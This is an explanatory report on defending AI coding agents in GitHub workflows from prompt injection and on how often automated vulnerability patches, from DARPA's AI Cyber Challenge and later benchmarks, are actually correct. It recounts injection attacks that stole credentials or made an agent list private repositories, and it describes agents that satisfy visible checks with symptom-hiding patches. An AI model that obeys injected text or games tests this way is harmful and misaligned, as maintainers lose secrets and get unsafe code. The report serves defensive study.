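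The Hacker News advises that a job handling outsiders' text should hold no secrets except the model's key and GitHub's temporary token. Anthropic warns against replacing that token with a maintainer's personal one. The temporary token expires when the job ends, but a personal token remains valid between runs, so an attacker might recover it in pieces over many runs.

Microsoft also recommends giving each workflow its own key for the model and setting alerts for unusual use. Separate keys would also limit the damage from an attack that Isbarov and colleagues describe but did not try, for legal and ethical reasons. An attacker could repeatedly submit material that breaks the model provider's rules until the provider suspends the key, and the project's reviews would stop without an obvious cause.

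### Where the output can go

An attacker who has made an agent read a secret still needs to get it out. In July 2025 StepSecurity described the Claude Code action's network access as unrestricted and recommended its own product as the remedy. That description may be out of date, because when Isbarov and colleagues tested workflows in 2026, the sandbox blocked attempts to send data to an outside server.

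In the credential thefts that succeeded, the secret left through GitHub itself, as in Comment and Control, so network limits would not have stopped them. Such limits are more useful against a hijacked agent that tries to download a program, provided the permitted sites don't host files from strangers. In Trail of Bits' attack on Copilot, the permitted sites did host such files.

Data can also leak through a public project's job logs. Anthropic leaves Claude's full output out of these logs by default, but GitHub's debug mode automatically includes it. A maintainer debugging a failing workflow could therefore publish whatever the agent reads.

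### Separating the reader from the writer

A project can also separate the step that reads outsiders' text from the step that can make changes. The agent reads an issue with read-only access and returns a result in a fixed format. A second job, with write access but no language model, checks the format and carries out the change. Microsoft refers maintainers to GitHub's Agentic Workflows for designs that isolate outsiders' text from the environment where commands run.

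This helps more when the agent's result can contain less. If an attacker hijacks an agent that sorts issues by choosing one of ten labels, the worst result is a wrong label, because the second job rejects anything else. But a patching agent has to return code, and a format check cannot tell whether the code is safe. The second job must also treat the agent's output as untrusted, which the later stage did not do in the Codex weakness that Elad Meged found.

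When someone mentions Claude in a comment and asks for a change, the Claude Code action commits the code to a new branch and replies with a link, which the person must follow to open the pull request. This manual step takes a few seconds and keeps a hijacked agent from proposing code unnoticed, though the person may open the pull request without reading the code.

### What the vendors' examples leave open

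Many projects start from a workflow that the vendor has published. Isbarov and colleagues recorded the settings of the five they tested:

| Published workflow | What starts it | GitHub token left on the runner's disk | What the agent may use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, reviewing pull requests | A pull request | Yes | Commands to view the pull request and comment on it |
| Claude Code, sorting issues | An issue from any user | Yes | No restriction |
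| Codex, reviewing pull requests | A pull request | Yes | Whatever Codex's standard sandbox allows |
| Gemini CLI | A pull request | No | Five text commands |
| Cline | Any issue comment that mentions it | Yes | No restriction |

Only Google's example keeps the token off the disk, although doing so takes just one line.

Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues contradicts the company's own advice. Anthropic calls access for users without write permission "RISKY" and recommends restricting the agent's tools wherever a project allows it, but the example gives everyone access and restricts no tools. All three Claude models still resisted the attacks that Isbarov and colleagues sent through issues, so in this workflow the model stopped attacks that the configuration could have stopped. The example for Cline had similar settings but ran on GPT-4o mini, and an issue got that agent to list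 the owner's private repositories.

### Text filters

The action also filters outsiders' text before Claude receives it. It strips HTML comments, invisible characters, hidden attributes and image alt text, and maintainers can choose whose comments Claude sees. Anthropic warns that attackers may find new ways to hide text and recommends that someone read the raw version of every outside contribution before Claude processes it.

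Tests on coding tasks suggest that filters work much better on hidden text than visible text. Removing HTML comments stopped every attack in Nakibly and Babo's replay, but PromptGuard missed nearly all the bug reports with openly stated dangerous requests.

Microsoft's suggested prompt warns the agent about untrusted text and limits it to one stated job. Microsoft published no measurement of how much this helps, and similar warnings did little for most of the systems that Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested.

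### An agent without permissions can still be wrong

A reviewer with no write access and no access to secrets or the network can still recommend a dangerous change. In the GitInject tests, all four attacks on the reviewer's verdict still worked after the researchers had restricted the agent's tools.

Removing the author's text, as Alexopoulos and colleagues did, can prevent some wrong verdicts because it changes what the agent reads. Limits on what the agent can do only affect what happens after a wrong verdict. These limits don't protect against unsafe code if the project merges whatever the agent approves, and if a person decides whether to merge, the outcome depends on how carefully that person reviews the code.

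### Human approval

GitHub can require a maintainer to approve a workflow before it runs on an outsider's contribution. Isbarov and colleagues point out that refusing approval stops every attack they studied, including the one that runs up the bill. Once the maintainer approves, the agent is as exposed as before, so the maintainer has to judge the contribution without the help of the agent's review.

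Some tools instead ask a person to approve individual actions. Users approve 93 per cent of such requests in Claude Code, according to NHI Mgmt Group's *Claude Code auto mode shows why agentic security needs runtime intent checks*, which draws on an analysis by Lasso Security. Most of these requests are probably harmless and deserve approval, so the high rate alone is little reason to doubt the safeguard. The share of harmful requests that people approve would be a more useful measure, but the article does not give it. An unattended workflow has nobody to ask, so maintainers have to set its permissions in advance.

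Approval before the merge matters most for code safety. A project can set GitHub to block every merge until a designated person approves it. *Repo safety*, documentation from the coding-agent company Charlie Labs, recommends cancelling an approval whenever someone adds new commits, because an attacker could otherwise get harmless code approved and then change it. It also advises keeping agents out of the group whose approval counts and protecting the members' credentials, because GitHub cannot detect when an agent is using a person's account.

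GitHub can require a person to approve a pull request, but it can't check whether that person understood the change. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests reviewed by people was falling. Requiring human approval would have raised that share, but it would not have given reviewers more time.

Some evidence also supports human review. Demir's warning stopped the malicious contribution to myNetwork. METR's maintainers objected to many patches that had passed automated tests, although those patches contained no planted attacks.

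An experiment to measure how often maintainers catch such attacks would need to hide them among ordinary work and vary whether the maintainer sees the agent's favourable review first. If seeing the review makes maintainers less careful, a project could have them record their own judgement before reading it, at least for changes to logins, permissions and the workflows.

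## The AI Cyber Challenge: how many of the patches were correct

Patching agents also write wrong patches when nobody is attacking them. The largest public record of such errors comes from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the competition, based on the finalists' code, the organisers' database and questions put to all seven teams. The researchers include organisers of the competition and members of three teams, among them the winner, Team Atlanta, which also helped to fund the work.

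### How the final worked

DARPA ran AIxCC with ARPA-H, a US government agency for health research. Seven of 42 entrants reached the final, each with a cyber reasoning system (CRS) that had to find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. The systems ran for about 143 hours. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

The organisers built 48 scored challenges from 24 open-source projects written in C or Java, such as the network analyser Wireshark. In 16 challenges, a system had to search the whole project for flaws. In the other 32, it had to look for flaws in a change to the project, as a reviewer does with a pull request.

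The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. They wrote most of them by hand, modelling them on old flaws, so that the language models could not have learned the answers in training. For one challenge, they added a new protocol handler to the data-transfer tool curl, according to *AIxCC curl details* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), a post by curl's maintainer.

The systems earned points for four kinds of submission:

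| Submission | What it had to contain | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability (PoV) | An input that reliably crashes the program | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | A change that removes a flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Assessment | A verdict on whether a code scanner's report describes a real flaw | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | A link between the proof, patch or report that concern the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

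The organisers valued patches more than proofs because a patch saves developers more work. Earlier submissions earned more points. A correct patch was worth 6 × (0.5 + t/2T) points, where T is the time allowed for the challenge and t is the time left, so a patch submitted at the halfway point earned 4.5.

Nobody planted text to mislead the systems, which could access only the competition's server, approved language models and the material needed to build the projects. A set of 13 scanner reports came closest to deception, since 5 described flaws that did not exist, but these tested whether a system could recognise a false alarm. The results therefore show how often patching agents make mistakes without an attacker, unlike the experiments in which malicious bug reports led agents to write unsafe code.

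### From a crash to a submitted patch

All seven systems used much the same patching loop. It usually began with a proof of vulnerability (PoV) the system had found itself, often by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs until one crashes it. A language model used the crash report and searched the code to find the cause, then wrote a fix. Four systems treated finding the cause as a separate step.

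The system then built the patched program and ran the PoV again to see whether it still crashed. All but one system also ran the project's own tests. If a check failed, the model received the result and tried again. Once a patch had passed, most systems submitted it only if they had not already submitted one for the same flaw.

The loop depends heavily on the PoV, which the system uses to check whether a fix has worked. But Team Atlanta calls a patch that passes this check only "likely correct", because a patch can stop a crash without removing its cause. For example, a patch can wrap a Java program's entry point in code that catches every error, which stops the crash but leaves the flaw in place. AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) prohibits such patches. Its example is a program that releases the same block of memory twice, which a system "fixes" by deleting every instruction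 that releases memory.

The organisers also made the check stricter. In the semifinal, they scored each patch against a single PoV, but in the final a patch had to withstand every crashing input that any team or the organisers had for the same flaw. Suppose a program crashes on very wide images, and a team's PoV is an image 70,000 pixels wide. A patch that rejects only that width would stop the team's PoV, but a rival's image of 80,000 pixels would still crash the program, and the patch would earn nothing.

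Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) explains that the rule encouraged teams to repair the root cause instead of filtering out one input. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) notes that the rule also meant a team's proofs could defeat its rivals' patches and lower their accuracy. But a larger collection of crashing inputs still reveals only crashes, not whether a patch makes the program produce wrong output.

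### Why the published totals differ

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. The percentages reported for these results have since changed, although both counts have stayed the same.

At the award ceremony, the competition's programme manager, Andrew Carney, said 70 vulnerabilities had been planted. His slides, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, therefore show 77 per cent found and 61 per cent patched. News reports, including CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*, repeated these figures. DARPA later corrected the number planted to 63, the number Zhang and colleagues also use, which raises the shares to 86 per cent found and 68 per cent patched.

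DARPA's corrected article adds a new confusion by describing the 68 per cent as a share of the vulnerabilities that the systems had identified. It is a share of all those planted:

| The 43 patched vulnerabilities as a share of | Result |
|---|---|
| The 70 that DARPA first announced | 61% |
| The 63 that the organisers planted | 68% |
| The 54 that the systems found | 80% |

The second figure best measures how much of the whole task the systems completed, and the third comes closer to measuring how often finding a flaw led to a fix.

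All these figures combine the results of seven systems, so a vulnerability counts as patched if any one of them patched it. A project that ran only one system would have fewer vulnerabilities patched. The runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025), found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19.

Some projects had more unpatched flaws than others. Several teams detected the seven flaws planted in Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files, but none patched them. In PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, four flaws went unpatched because no system triggered them.

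The systems also found real vulnerabilities that the organisers had not planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, 6 in C projects and 12 in Java. It also counted 11 patches, all for Java flaws. Maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the C flaws.

Zhang and colleagues count 25 real vulnerabilities in ten projects, 12 of them patched. This lowers the share patched from 61 to 48 per cent, mainly because the number of known flaws grew. Neither source explains the increase, but later analysis probably identified more flaws in the same data. DARPA published its count while it was still reporting the flaws to maintainers, and Carney warned in the slides that more information would follow.

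Nobody knows how many real vulnerabilities the projects contain, so there is no total to compare against. Patches for these vulnerabilities were probably also checked less strictly, because the organisers could not have prepared crashing inputs for flaws they did not know about.

### Patch accuracy by team

The pooled totals exclude incorrect patches. Zhang and colleagues give the number of patches counted for each team and the share that were correct, so the number of correct patches can be calculated. The last two columns show two features of each system that are relevant to its accuracy.

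| Team | Patches counted | Correct | Accuracy | Submitted patches without a PoV | Calculated the smallest set of patches needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shellphish | 11 | 11 | 100% | No | Yes |
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 31 | 83.8% | No | Yes |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 19 | 79.2% | No | Yes |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 3 | 75.0% | No | Yes |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 | 33.3% | Yes | No |
| Theori | 63 | 20 | 31.7% | Yes | No |
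| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 14 | 23.3% | Yes | No |

Of the 202 patches, 99 (49 per cent) were correct. That average doesn't describe any team well, because Theori and Fuzzing Brain submitted 123 of the patches and got only 34 right (28 per cent). The other five teams got 65 of 79 right (82 per cent).

Under the competition's rules, a patch counted as inaccurate if it could not be applied, if the program no longer built with it, or if it fixed no known vulnerability. A patch also counted as inaccurate if the organisers did not select it for scoring, usually because the same team had submitted another patch for the same flaw. A redundant patch could therefore lower a team's accuracy even if it worked. A patch that built but failed the project's tests did not lower accuracy, because the organisers reasoned that developers normally revise a pull request after seeing test results.

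It is unclear how many of the inaccurate patches were merely redundant. Zhang and colleagues describe their counts as excluding duplicates, yet they suspect that Theori and Fuzzing Brain had low rates partly because the teams generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. They also found that most of the two teams' invalid submissions came in bursts on one or two challenges. One such burst can give a system a poor overall rate even if it generally performs well.

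Theori, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse were also the only teams that submitted patches for suspected flaws without a PoV. This can help when a flaw is easy to see in the code but hard to trigger. The three teams knew it was risky and delayed these patches. Theori waited at least 45 minutes and also considered how well its patches with PoVs had done, Fuzzing Brain waited until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse waited until 30 minutes before the deadline. Team Atlanta's system could also write patches without PoVs, but the team decided against it after much debate and tests on its own benchmark.

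The four teams that required a PoV and calculated the smallest set of patches got 64 of 76 right (84 per cent), compared with 35 of 126 (28 per cent) for the three that did neither. The two practices always occurred together, so the results cannot show which mattered more. Both affect which patches a team submits, so the low rates are weaker evidence of poor patch writing than they seem. Theori submitted 20 correct patches, one more than Trail of Bits. Team Atlanta credits Theori with three correct patches made without a PoV.

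A maintainer would still notice the difference. Theori's 20 good patches came with 43 others, and somebody would have had to sort them.

The high rates also need some caution. A system that was right 80 per cent of the time would get 11 patches in a row right about 9 per cent of the time (0.8<sup>11</sup>), so Shellphish's perfect record could be partly luck. Zhang and colleagues attribute the record to strict filtering and to the particular challenges that the team patched. The figure for 42-b3yond-6ug is not very informative, because the team lost most of its patches to a fault in its submission software.

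### What a wrong patch cost

The organisers multiplied a team's points on each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)<sup>4</sup>, where r is the share of its submissions that were accurate. The fourth power makes the penalty tiny for an accurate team and steep for a very inaccurate one:

| Share of accurate submissions (r) | Multiplier | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9999 | 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.9375 | 6% |
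| 40% | 0.8704 | 13% |
| 20% | 0.5904 | 41% |

This made some guessing worthwhile. Suppose a system has earned 12 points on one challenge for a correct proof, patch and bundle. Three wrong patches would lower its accuracy to 50 per cent and its score by 0.75 points. Seven wrong patches would lower its accuracy to 30 per cent and its score by 2.9 points, which is less than the 3-point minimum for a correct patch. If the system's eighth guess was right and earned that minimum, it would finish with about 12.5 points, slightly more than if it had never guessed.

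The organisers wanted a penalty that left teams room to experiment. A maintainer would probably penalise errors more heavily. If half of a tool's submissions were wrong, it would be far more than 6 per cent less valuable to the people who had to check them.

The penalty nevertheless decided second place, moving Trail of Bits ahead of Theori. The categories on Carney's scoreboard add up to 227.0 points for Theori and 220.0 for Trail of Bits before the penalty. Of Theori's submissions of all kinds, 44.4 per cent were accurate, against 89.3 per cent for Trail of Bits. The formula would have taken 9.5 per cent off Theori's score if applied to the whole, but the organisers applied it to each challenge separately. Because many of the errors fell on a few challenges, Theori lost 7.2 per cent, or 16.3 points, while Trail of Bits lost 0.6 points.

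Theori therefore finished with 210.7 points and Trail of Bits with 219.4. A penalty of up to about 3.3 per cent would have left Theori in second place, which paid $1.5 million more than third. Soon after the ceremony, before DARPA released the data, Trail of Bits suspected that accuracy had been a deciding factor.

Scores depended on keeping the system running as well as on accuracy. Team Atlanta won by a wide margin mainly because its system worked throughout the competition, while the systems from Trail of Bits and Theori stopped earning many points partway through. One likely cause of their slowdown was a Wireshark challenge whose compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space.

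### Patches that passed every check and were still wrong

A patch earned points only if it stopped all the known crashes and passed the available tests. The rules provided for further review after the round, but the accuracy figures mostly reflect those two automated checks, so they don't measure how many accepted patches a careful developer would have rejected.

Zhang and colleagues addressed this by comparing two agents on the 63 planted vulnerabilities outside the competition. The agents were Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, a fairly simple agent that was also part of Team Atlanta's system. The researchers ran each agent three times and combined the results. Experts then read the patches that had passed every automated check.

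| Agent | Vulnerabilities with a patch that passed every check | Patches the experts found wrong | Vulnerabilities correctly patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 of 63 (84%) | 20 of 53 (38%) | 33 of 63 (52%) |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 of 63 (90%) | 26 of 57 (46%) | 31 of 63 (49%) |

The automated checks greatly overstated how many flaws each agent had fixed. They also ranked the agents in the wrong order, because MultiRetrieval passed more checks but fixed fewer flaws, though the difference is small. The results combine three runs, so they are probably better than a single run's would have been.

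The agents described above date from the time of the competition. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports that the best set-ups of early 2026 correctly patched about 45 of the same 63 vulnerabilities, and that about a fifth of the patches that looked successful were still wrong.

A semantically incorrect patch passes the automated checks but leaves the fault in place, or breaks or changes the program's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues sort these patches into five groups.

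Some patches remove a symptom without fixing its cause. In PDFBox, certain files sent the program into an endless loop, and the usual mistake was to stop the loop after a fixed number of iterations. The PoV then finishes in time, so the check passes, but the logic that kept the loop going is still wrong. The limit could also cut off a legitimate file that needs more iterations.

Incomplete fixes address the right cause but do not remove it everywhere. Another PDFBox flaw let a document use XML, a common data format, to make the program open files outside the document. An agent disabled several dangerous features of the XML parser but missed one critical setting. In mongoose, a library for building web servers, the agents fixed the source files named in the crash report but not the combined file that the project compiles. The project merges many source files into that one file, and markers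 in it make crash reports name the originals instead.

A patch can also remove the vulnerability and damage something else. The image library libavif calculates a pixel's colour partly from its neighbours. One patch stopped a crash in the library but handled the neighbours wrongly, so the colours at the edges of the picture were incorrect. In commons-compress, which unpacks archives, a patch had to stop links inside an archive from leading outside the destination folder. It rewrote relative links as full paths instead of only checking them, so the links would break if a user moved the folder. The projects' tests covered neither behaviour.

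In other cases, the patch introduced a new bug. A patch to shadowsocks-libev, a network proxy, added an extra instruction that prevented part of the data-encoding code from running. A patch to systemd, which manages services on Linux computers, removed a call that releases memory, so the program kept memory it no longer needed.

The last group consists of errors that only somebody who knows the subject would notice. Some patches to Wireshark, which reads network packets, confused the length written in a packet with the length Wireshark had verified. This matters for security because the sender can write any length in the packet. An agent can't tell from the crash report which length to trust.

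The worst patches for security are those that leave the flaw in place. A maintainer who merges one will probably close the report and stop looking, even though an attacker may still be able to exploit the flaw. A patch that alters the program's behaviour is usually less dangerous, and users are more likely to notice the change.

The agents did best on textbook flaws, where the crash report pointed to the faulty line and the fix was standard, such as checking a size before copying data. Some planted flaws were even easier because they were artificial back doors marked with the word "flag", as in hacking contests, and the agent only had to delete them. Real vulnerabilities are not labelled, so results on planted flaws may overstate how well the agents patch real ones. The systems patched none of the six real C flaws, which is consistent with this, though six is a small sample.

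### What the more accurate systems did differently

The competing systems did better than the two laboratory agents on difficult flaws. They correctly patched 16 that neither agent could, including the mongoose flaw with the misleading crash report and the commonly mishandled memory error in systemd. The laboratory agents correctly patched nine that no competitor did. If the competitors patched 43 in total, as DARPA reports, then both groups patched 27 of the 63 flaws, and 11 received no correct patch from either group.

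Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the nine misses to circumstances, not a lack of skill. A system might never have found the flaw, or might have had too many flaws to work on at once. In one Wireshark case, Team Atlanta's system included the agent that solved the problem in the laboratory, but the team allowed only 30 minutes for each flaw, and building Wireshark took most of that time.

The researchers link the higher accuracy rates to three kinds of check. One is to test each patch on several crashing inputs, which can expose an incomplete fix that happens to stop the first crash. To save time, Team Atlanta used a single input while its agents were revising a patch, then all known inputs before submitting it. Trail of Bits used up to 15 inputs and Shellphish up to 20.

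Shellphish also fuzzed each patched program for five minutes, looking for new inputs that still crashed it. Fuzzing Brain did the same for 25 seconds, but only for patches without a PoV.

Finally, some teams used language models to criticise patches. Team Atlanta asked one whether a patch addressed the root cause, and Shellphish asked whether it was superficial, easy to bypass or likely to have side effects. Trail of Bits used a separate agent that analysed failed attempts to guide the next one.

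No experiment has measured how much each check contributed. Zhang and colleagues did not switch the checks off one at a time, which would have been very expensive with systems of this size. The comparison between teams suggests that testing patches on crashing inputs does not ensure accuracy, because Theori tested its patches on all the crashing inputs it had and still had a low accuracy rate. For a patch without a PoV, there may be no such input to test.

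The checks also took time, and the scoring rewarded speed. Team Atlanta reports that rebuilding and testing a large project can take many minutes. Shellphish held its patches for at least an hour to choose the best set, even though each patch then earned fewer points. An ordinary project rarely has to decide within hours whether to merge a patch, so it could fuzz patches for longer than any finalist did.

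More inputs and more fuzzing would help mainly against patches that leave a crash behind. They would not have caught the wrong colours in libavif or the rewritten links in commons-compress, because nothing crashed. A language model might notice such a change, but AI judges have accepted harmful changes as normal repairs. Zhang and colleagues list evaluating semantic correctness among the problems that future competitions should take up. Until there is a better method, the most direct remedy is to test the behaviour that the patch might disturb. For libavif, that would mean comparing the edges of a converted picture with those of a correct version.

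## Patching agents since the AI Cyber Challenge

In recent tests, the best patching agents stopped the reported crash in more than nine out of ten cases. When researchers applied stricter checks, between a third and two fifths of those patches failed. Readers can therefore learn little from a published success rate unless it comes with a description of the check used.

### One agent under five checks

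*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 213 vulnerabilities in 32 C or C++ projects. Each agent received the source code, a crash report and a proof of vulnerability (PoV), and it could build and run the program. The researchers chose vulnerabilities whose cause lies outside the functions listed in the crash report, because agents often only add a check where the program crashed. They also moved each vulnerability into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it, so that a model could not repeat a published fix from memory.

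The table covers the patches written by OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, the most successful of the 11 agents. Each row adds a check to the ones above it. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Check | How it works | Patches that still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Original PoV | Run the supplied input again | 207 of 213 (97%) |
| Other crashing inputs | Run further inputs, found by fuzzing, that crash the unpatched program but not a correctly fixed one | 174 (82%) |
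| Project tests and memory errors | Run the project's own tests, and look for new memory errors on harmless inputs | 144 (68%) |
| Program output | Compare the output on harmless inputs with that of the correctly fixed program | 126 (59%) |
| Expert reading | Read the remaining patches for causes that are only partly fixed | 117 (55%) |

Of the 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed a later automated check, 41 added a narrow safeguard near the crash. Such a safeguard can leave the underlying bug in place, as it did in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. The mruby compiler sometimes arranged a function's arguments wrongly, and the program crashed later, when another component tried to read them. An agent stopped the reported crash by adding a check to that component, but the compiler still made the mistake, and similar code elsewhere could still read memory it should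 not.

Comparing outputs could reject a good patch that just does things differently, so the researchers read the 18 Codex patches that had failed only this check. None of them properly fixed the flaw. Claude Code's patch for assimp, which imports 3D models, stopped a memory overflow but also changed the number of faces in the imported model.

The 59 per cent is probably lower than the rate for ordinary crashes, because the researchers selected flaws that are hard to locate. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per flaw lifted Codex's result only to 61.5 per cent, and 67 of the tasks were not solved by any of the 11 agents.

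### Competition systems against general coding agents

Shen and colleagues also ran the top three systems from the AI Cyber Challenge with current models. Buttercup and RoboDuck used GPT-5.6 Sol, and Atlantis used both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Agent | Stopped the original crash | Passed every automated check |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 58.2% |
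| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, from Team Atlanta | 92.0% | 48.4% |
| Buttercup, from Trail of Bits | 72.3% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% |
| RoboDuck, from Theori | 46.5% | 29.6% |

The specialised systems did worse than general coding agents running the same models, although Atlantis could spend up to $20 on each flaw and the others only $5. Their designers had built in fixed procedures to make up for the weaker planning of earlier models. One of Atlantis's agents, for example, is allowed to change only one function per patch. Buttercup wrote no patch in 23.5 per cent of tasks because its component for looking up relevant code found nothing.

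The number of crashes an agent stops is also a poor predictor of how many tasks it solves. For example, OpenHands with GPT-5 stopped far more crashes than Buttercup but solved slightly fewer tasks.

Shen and colleagues tested the AI companies' general coding agents, not dedicated security products such as Google's CodeMender or OpenAI's Aardvark, which may check their patches more thoroughly before proposing them.

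### PatchIsland and the value of good tests

Atlantis's patching component was the most productive in the competition. Its developers, Kim, Min and colleagues (*PATCHISLAND*, 2026), designed it for services that continuously fuzz open-source projects and keep producing new crashes, many with the same cause.

When a crash arrives, PatchIsland first reruns the crashing input on the versions of the program it has already patched. If an existing patch stops the crash, the system treats the crash as a duplicate. Otherwise it passes the crash to several workers, each of which tries one agent after another until a patch builds, stops the crash and passes the project's tests. The system accepts the first such patch. This favours hasty agents, which tend to delete a function or return before the faulty line, so each worker starts with the agents Kim and colleagues found most reliable. Finally, the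 system tests the new patch on crashes that earlier patches stopped, and merges it with an earlier patch if it stops those too.

Sorting crashes this way works only if the patches are correct. A patch that merely hides errors could make an unrelated crash look like a duplicate, and the flaw behind that crash would then stay unrepaired. In the competition's final, incorrect patches led PatchIsland to discard three crashing inputs, though all three were real duplicates.

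In a test by its developers, Kim and colleagues, PatchIsland produced patches for 84 of 92 planted vulnerabilities, compared with 57 for Buttercup and 16 for RoboDuck. These patches stopped the PoV and passed the project's tests, but the test did not measure how many were correct. The developers had to separate the rival patching components from their full systems, which may have put Buttercup and RoboDuck at a disadvantage.

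Their account of the final is more informative, because they read the 42 patches that PatchIsland had submitted there:

| Type of flaw | Patches submitted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Planted by the organisers | 28 | 27 (96%) |
| Not planted deliberately | 14 | 4 (29%) |

The second group contains both real vulnerabilities and flaws that the organisers introduced by accident. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the organisers having prepared tests of the program's normal behaviour only for the flaws they planted, so bad patches in the second group were less likely to be caught. The numbers are small, and the unplanned flaws may also have been harder to fix. Even so, the second group is closer to everyday use, since a newly discovered vulnerability seldom comes with a test written for it.

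### Tests that developers wrote for the real fix

When developers fix a flaw, they often add a test of how the repaired code should behave. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected 112 old bugs with such tests from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. They hid each test from the agent and ran it on the finished patch.

One case is a flaw in PHP's range() function, which produces a list of values between two limits. If one limit was a decimal number and the other was an empty list, the function treated the list as text and crashed. An agent could stop the crash by making the function reject any pair of limits unless both are text. But PHP deliberately accepts a number paired with text that contains a number, as in range(9.9, '0'), and converts the text. The strict patch would break programs that rely on this, yet it passes all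 of PHP's older tests. Only the test that the developers added with their own fix reveals the problem.

Le and colleagues gave three Claude models the same agent software and the same instructions:

| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the developers' new test | Crash-stopping patches that failed the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
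| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

Newer models write better patches, but a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stop the crash still fail. The projects' older tests would have caught few of these failures, because about 95 per cent of Opus 4.7's patches passed them.

A patch that fails a test may still fix the vulnerability. The strict PHP patch, for example, removes the crash, and some developers' tests may require a particular design when another would be just as safe. So the last column is best read as the share of patches that don't do what the maintainers wanted.

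Agents also tend to satisfy whichever check they can see. When Le and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4 the source code of the PoVs for the Go projects, the share of patches that stopped the crash rose from 69.4 to 95.2 per cent, but the share that passed the developers' hidden test rose only from 41.9 to 48.4 per cent.

Another weakness of tests on old vulnerabilities is that the official fix is already public. In separate trials by Le and colleagues, Claude Code found one fix by searching the web and another in the project's history. On SEC-bench, an earlier collection of 300 flaws, Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of agents' patches closely resembled the developers' own. They suspect memorisation, although two competent programmers can also write the same short fix independently.

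Patches for ordinary bugs can also pass all of a project's tests and still be wrong, according to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025). *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) gives the counts from that research. Of 877 patches that SWE-bench Verified had accepted, 68 failed when the researchers ran all the available developers' tests. Automatically generated tests showed that 260 behaved differently from the developers' fix. The researchers examined 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but could not decide about the other 51, often because nobody had specified what the program should do. A difference in behaviour is therefore a reason to examine a patch more closely, but not proof that it is wrong.

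### Attacking the patch

A project can also look for a new way to exploit the flaw after an agent has patched it. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) gives this job to a second agent. The first agent repairs the program until the original PoV no longer works. The second then tries to exploit the same weakness another way, and if it succeeds, the next patch has to block that exploit too. The agents go through up to four such rounds. Separate software runs every exploit and prevents the patching agent from altering the exploits and the attacking agent from weakening the program.

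In 41 of 101 runs on known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects, the attacking agent broke a patch that had blocked the original proof of vulnerability (PoV). Some of the new exploits may have been minor variations of the old ones, so the researchers treat 41 per cent as an upper limit on the rate of distinct attacks. Both agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Stronger models might write better patches and also find more ways around them.

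The researchers tested the final patches with exploits that neither agent had seen. For 65 of the 101 vulnerabilities, a patch written in a single attempt, with no attacking agent, blocked every exploit that the official fix blocks. The full procedure raised that number to 76. It also raised the average cost per vulnerability from $0.45 to $2.09, which is still little compared with the cost of a maintainer's time.

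Human developers make the same kind of mistake. In 2016, the developers of plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives, added a check to keep files inside the chosen folder. Like the restored SEND code, it also accepted a neighbouring folder with a similar name, and the developers closed this gap more than nine years later. For 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities, Iranmanesh and colleagues found routes that the official fix appeared to leave open, and developers had since closed 14 such gaps. An incomplete patch from an agent is therefore not always worse than what the project would otherwise have had.

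### Checks that work before anyone has written a fix

The strictest tests in PatchBench compare a patch with a correct one, and Le and colleagues used developers' tests that came with the official fix. A project with a newly reported flaw has neither a correct patch nor such tests. Its developers can still fuzz the patched program for other crashing inputs and have an agent attack it. Shen and colleagues also suggest comparing the program's output before and after the patch, but this check is weaker because a correct patch may have to change the output.

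Rerunning the exploit is the easiest way to check a patch, but the least informative. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a prototype that wrote patches for 23 findings. In each case, the exploit worked before the patch, failed after it, and worked again once the patch was removed. According to the paper, this result does not measure general correctness or whether maintainers would accept the patches. The agent also reported the outcomes itself, and nobody reran the tests.

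According to *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), expert review is usually reliable because the reviewer works out the cause of the flaw and judges whether the patch removes it. But it takes a lot of skilled labour, which patching agents are supposed to save.

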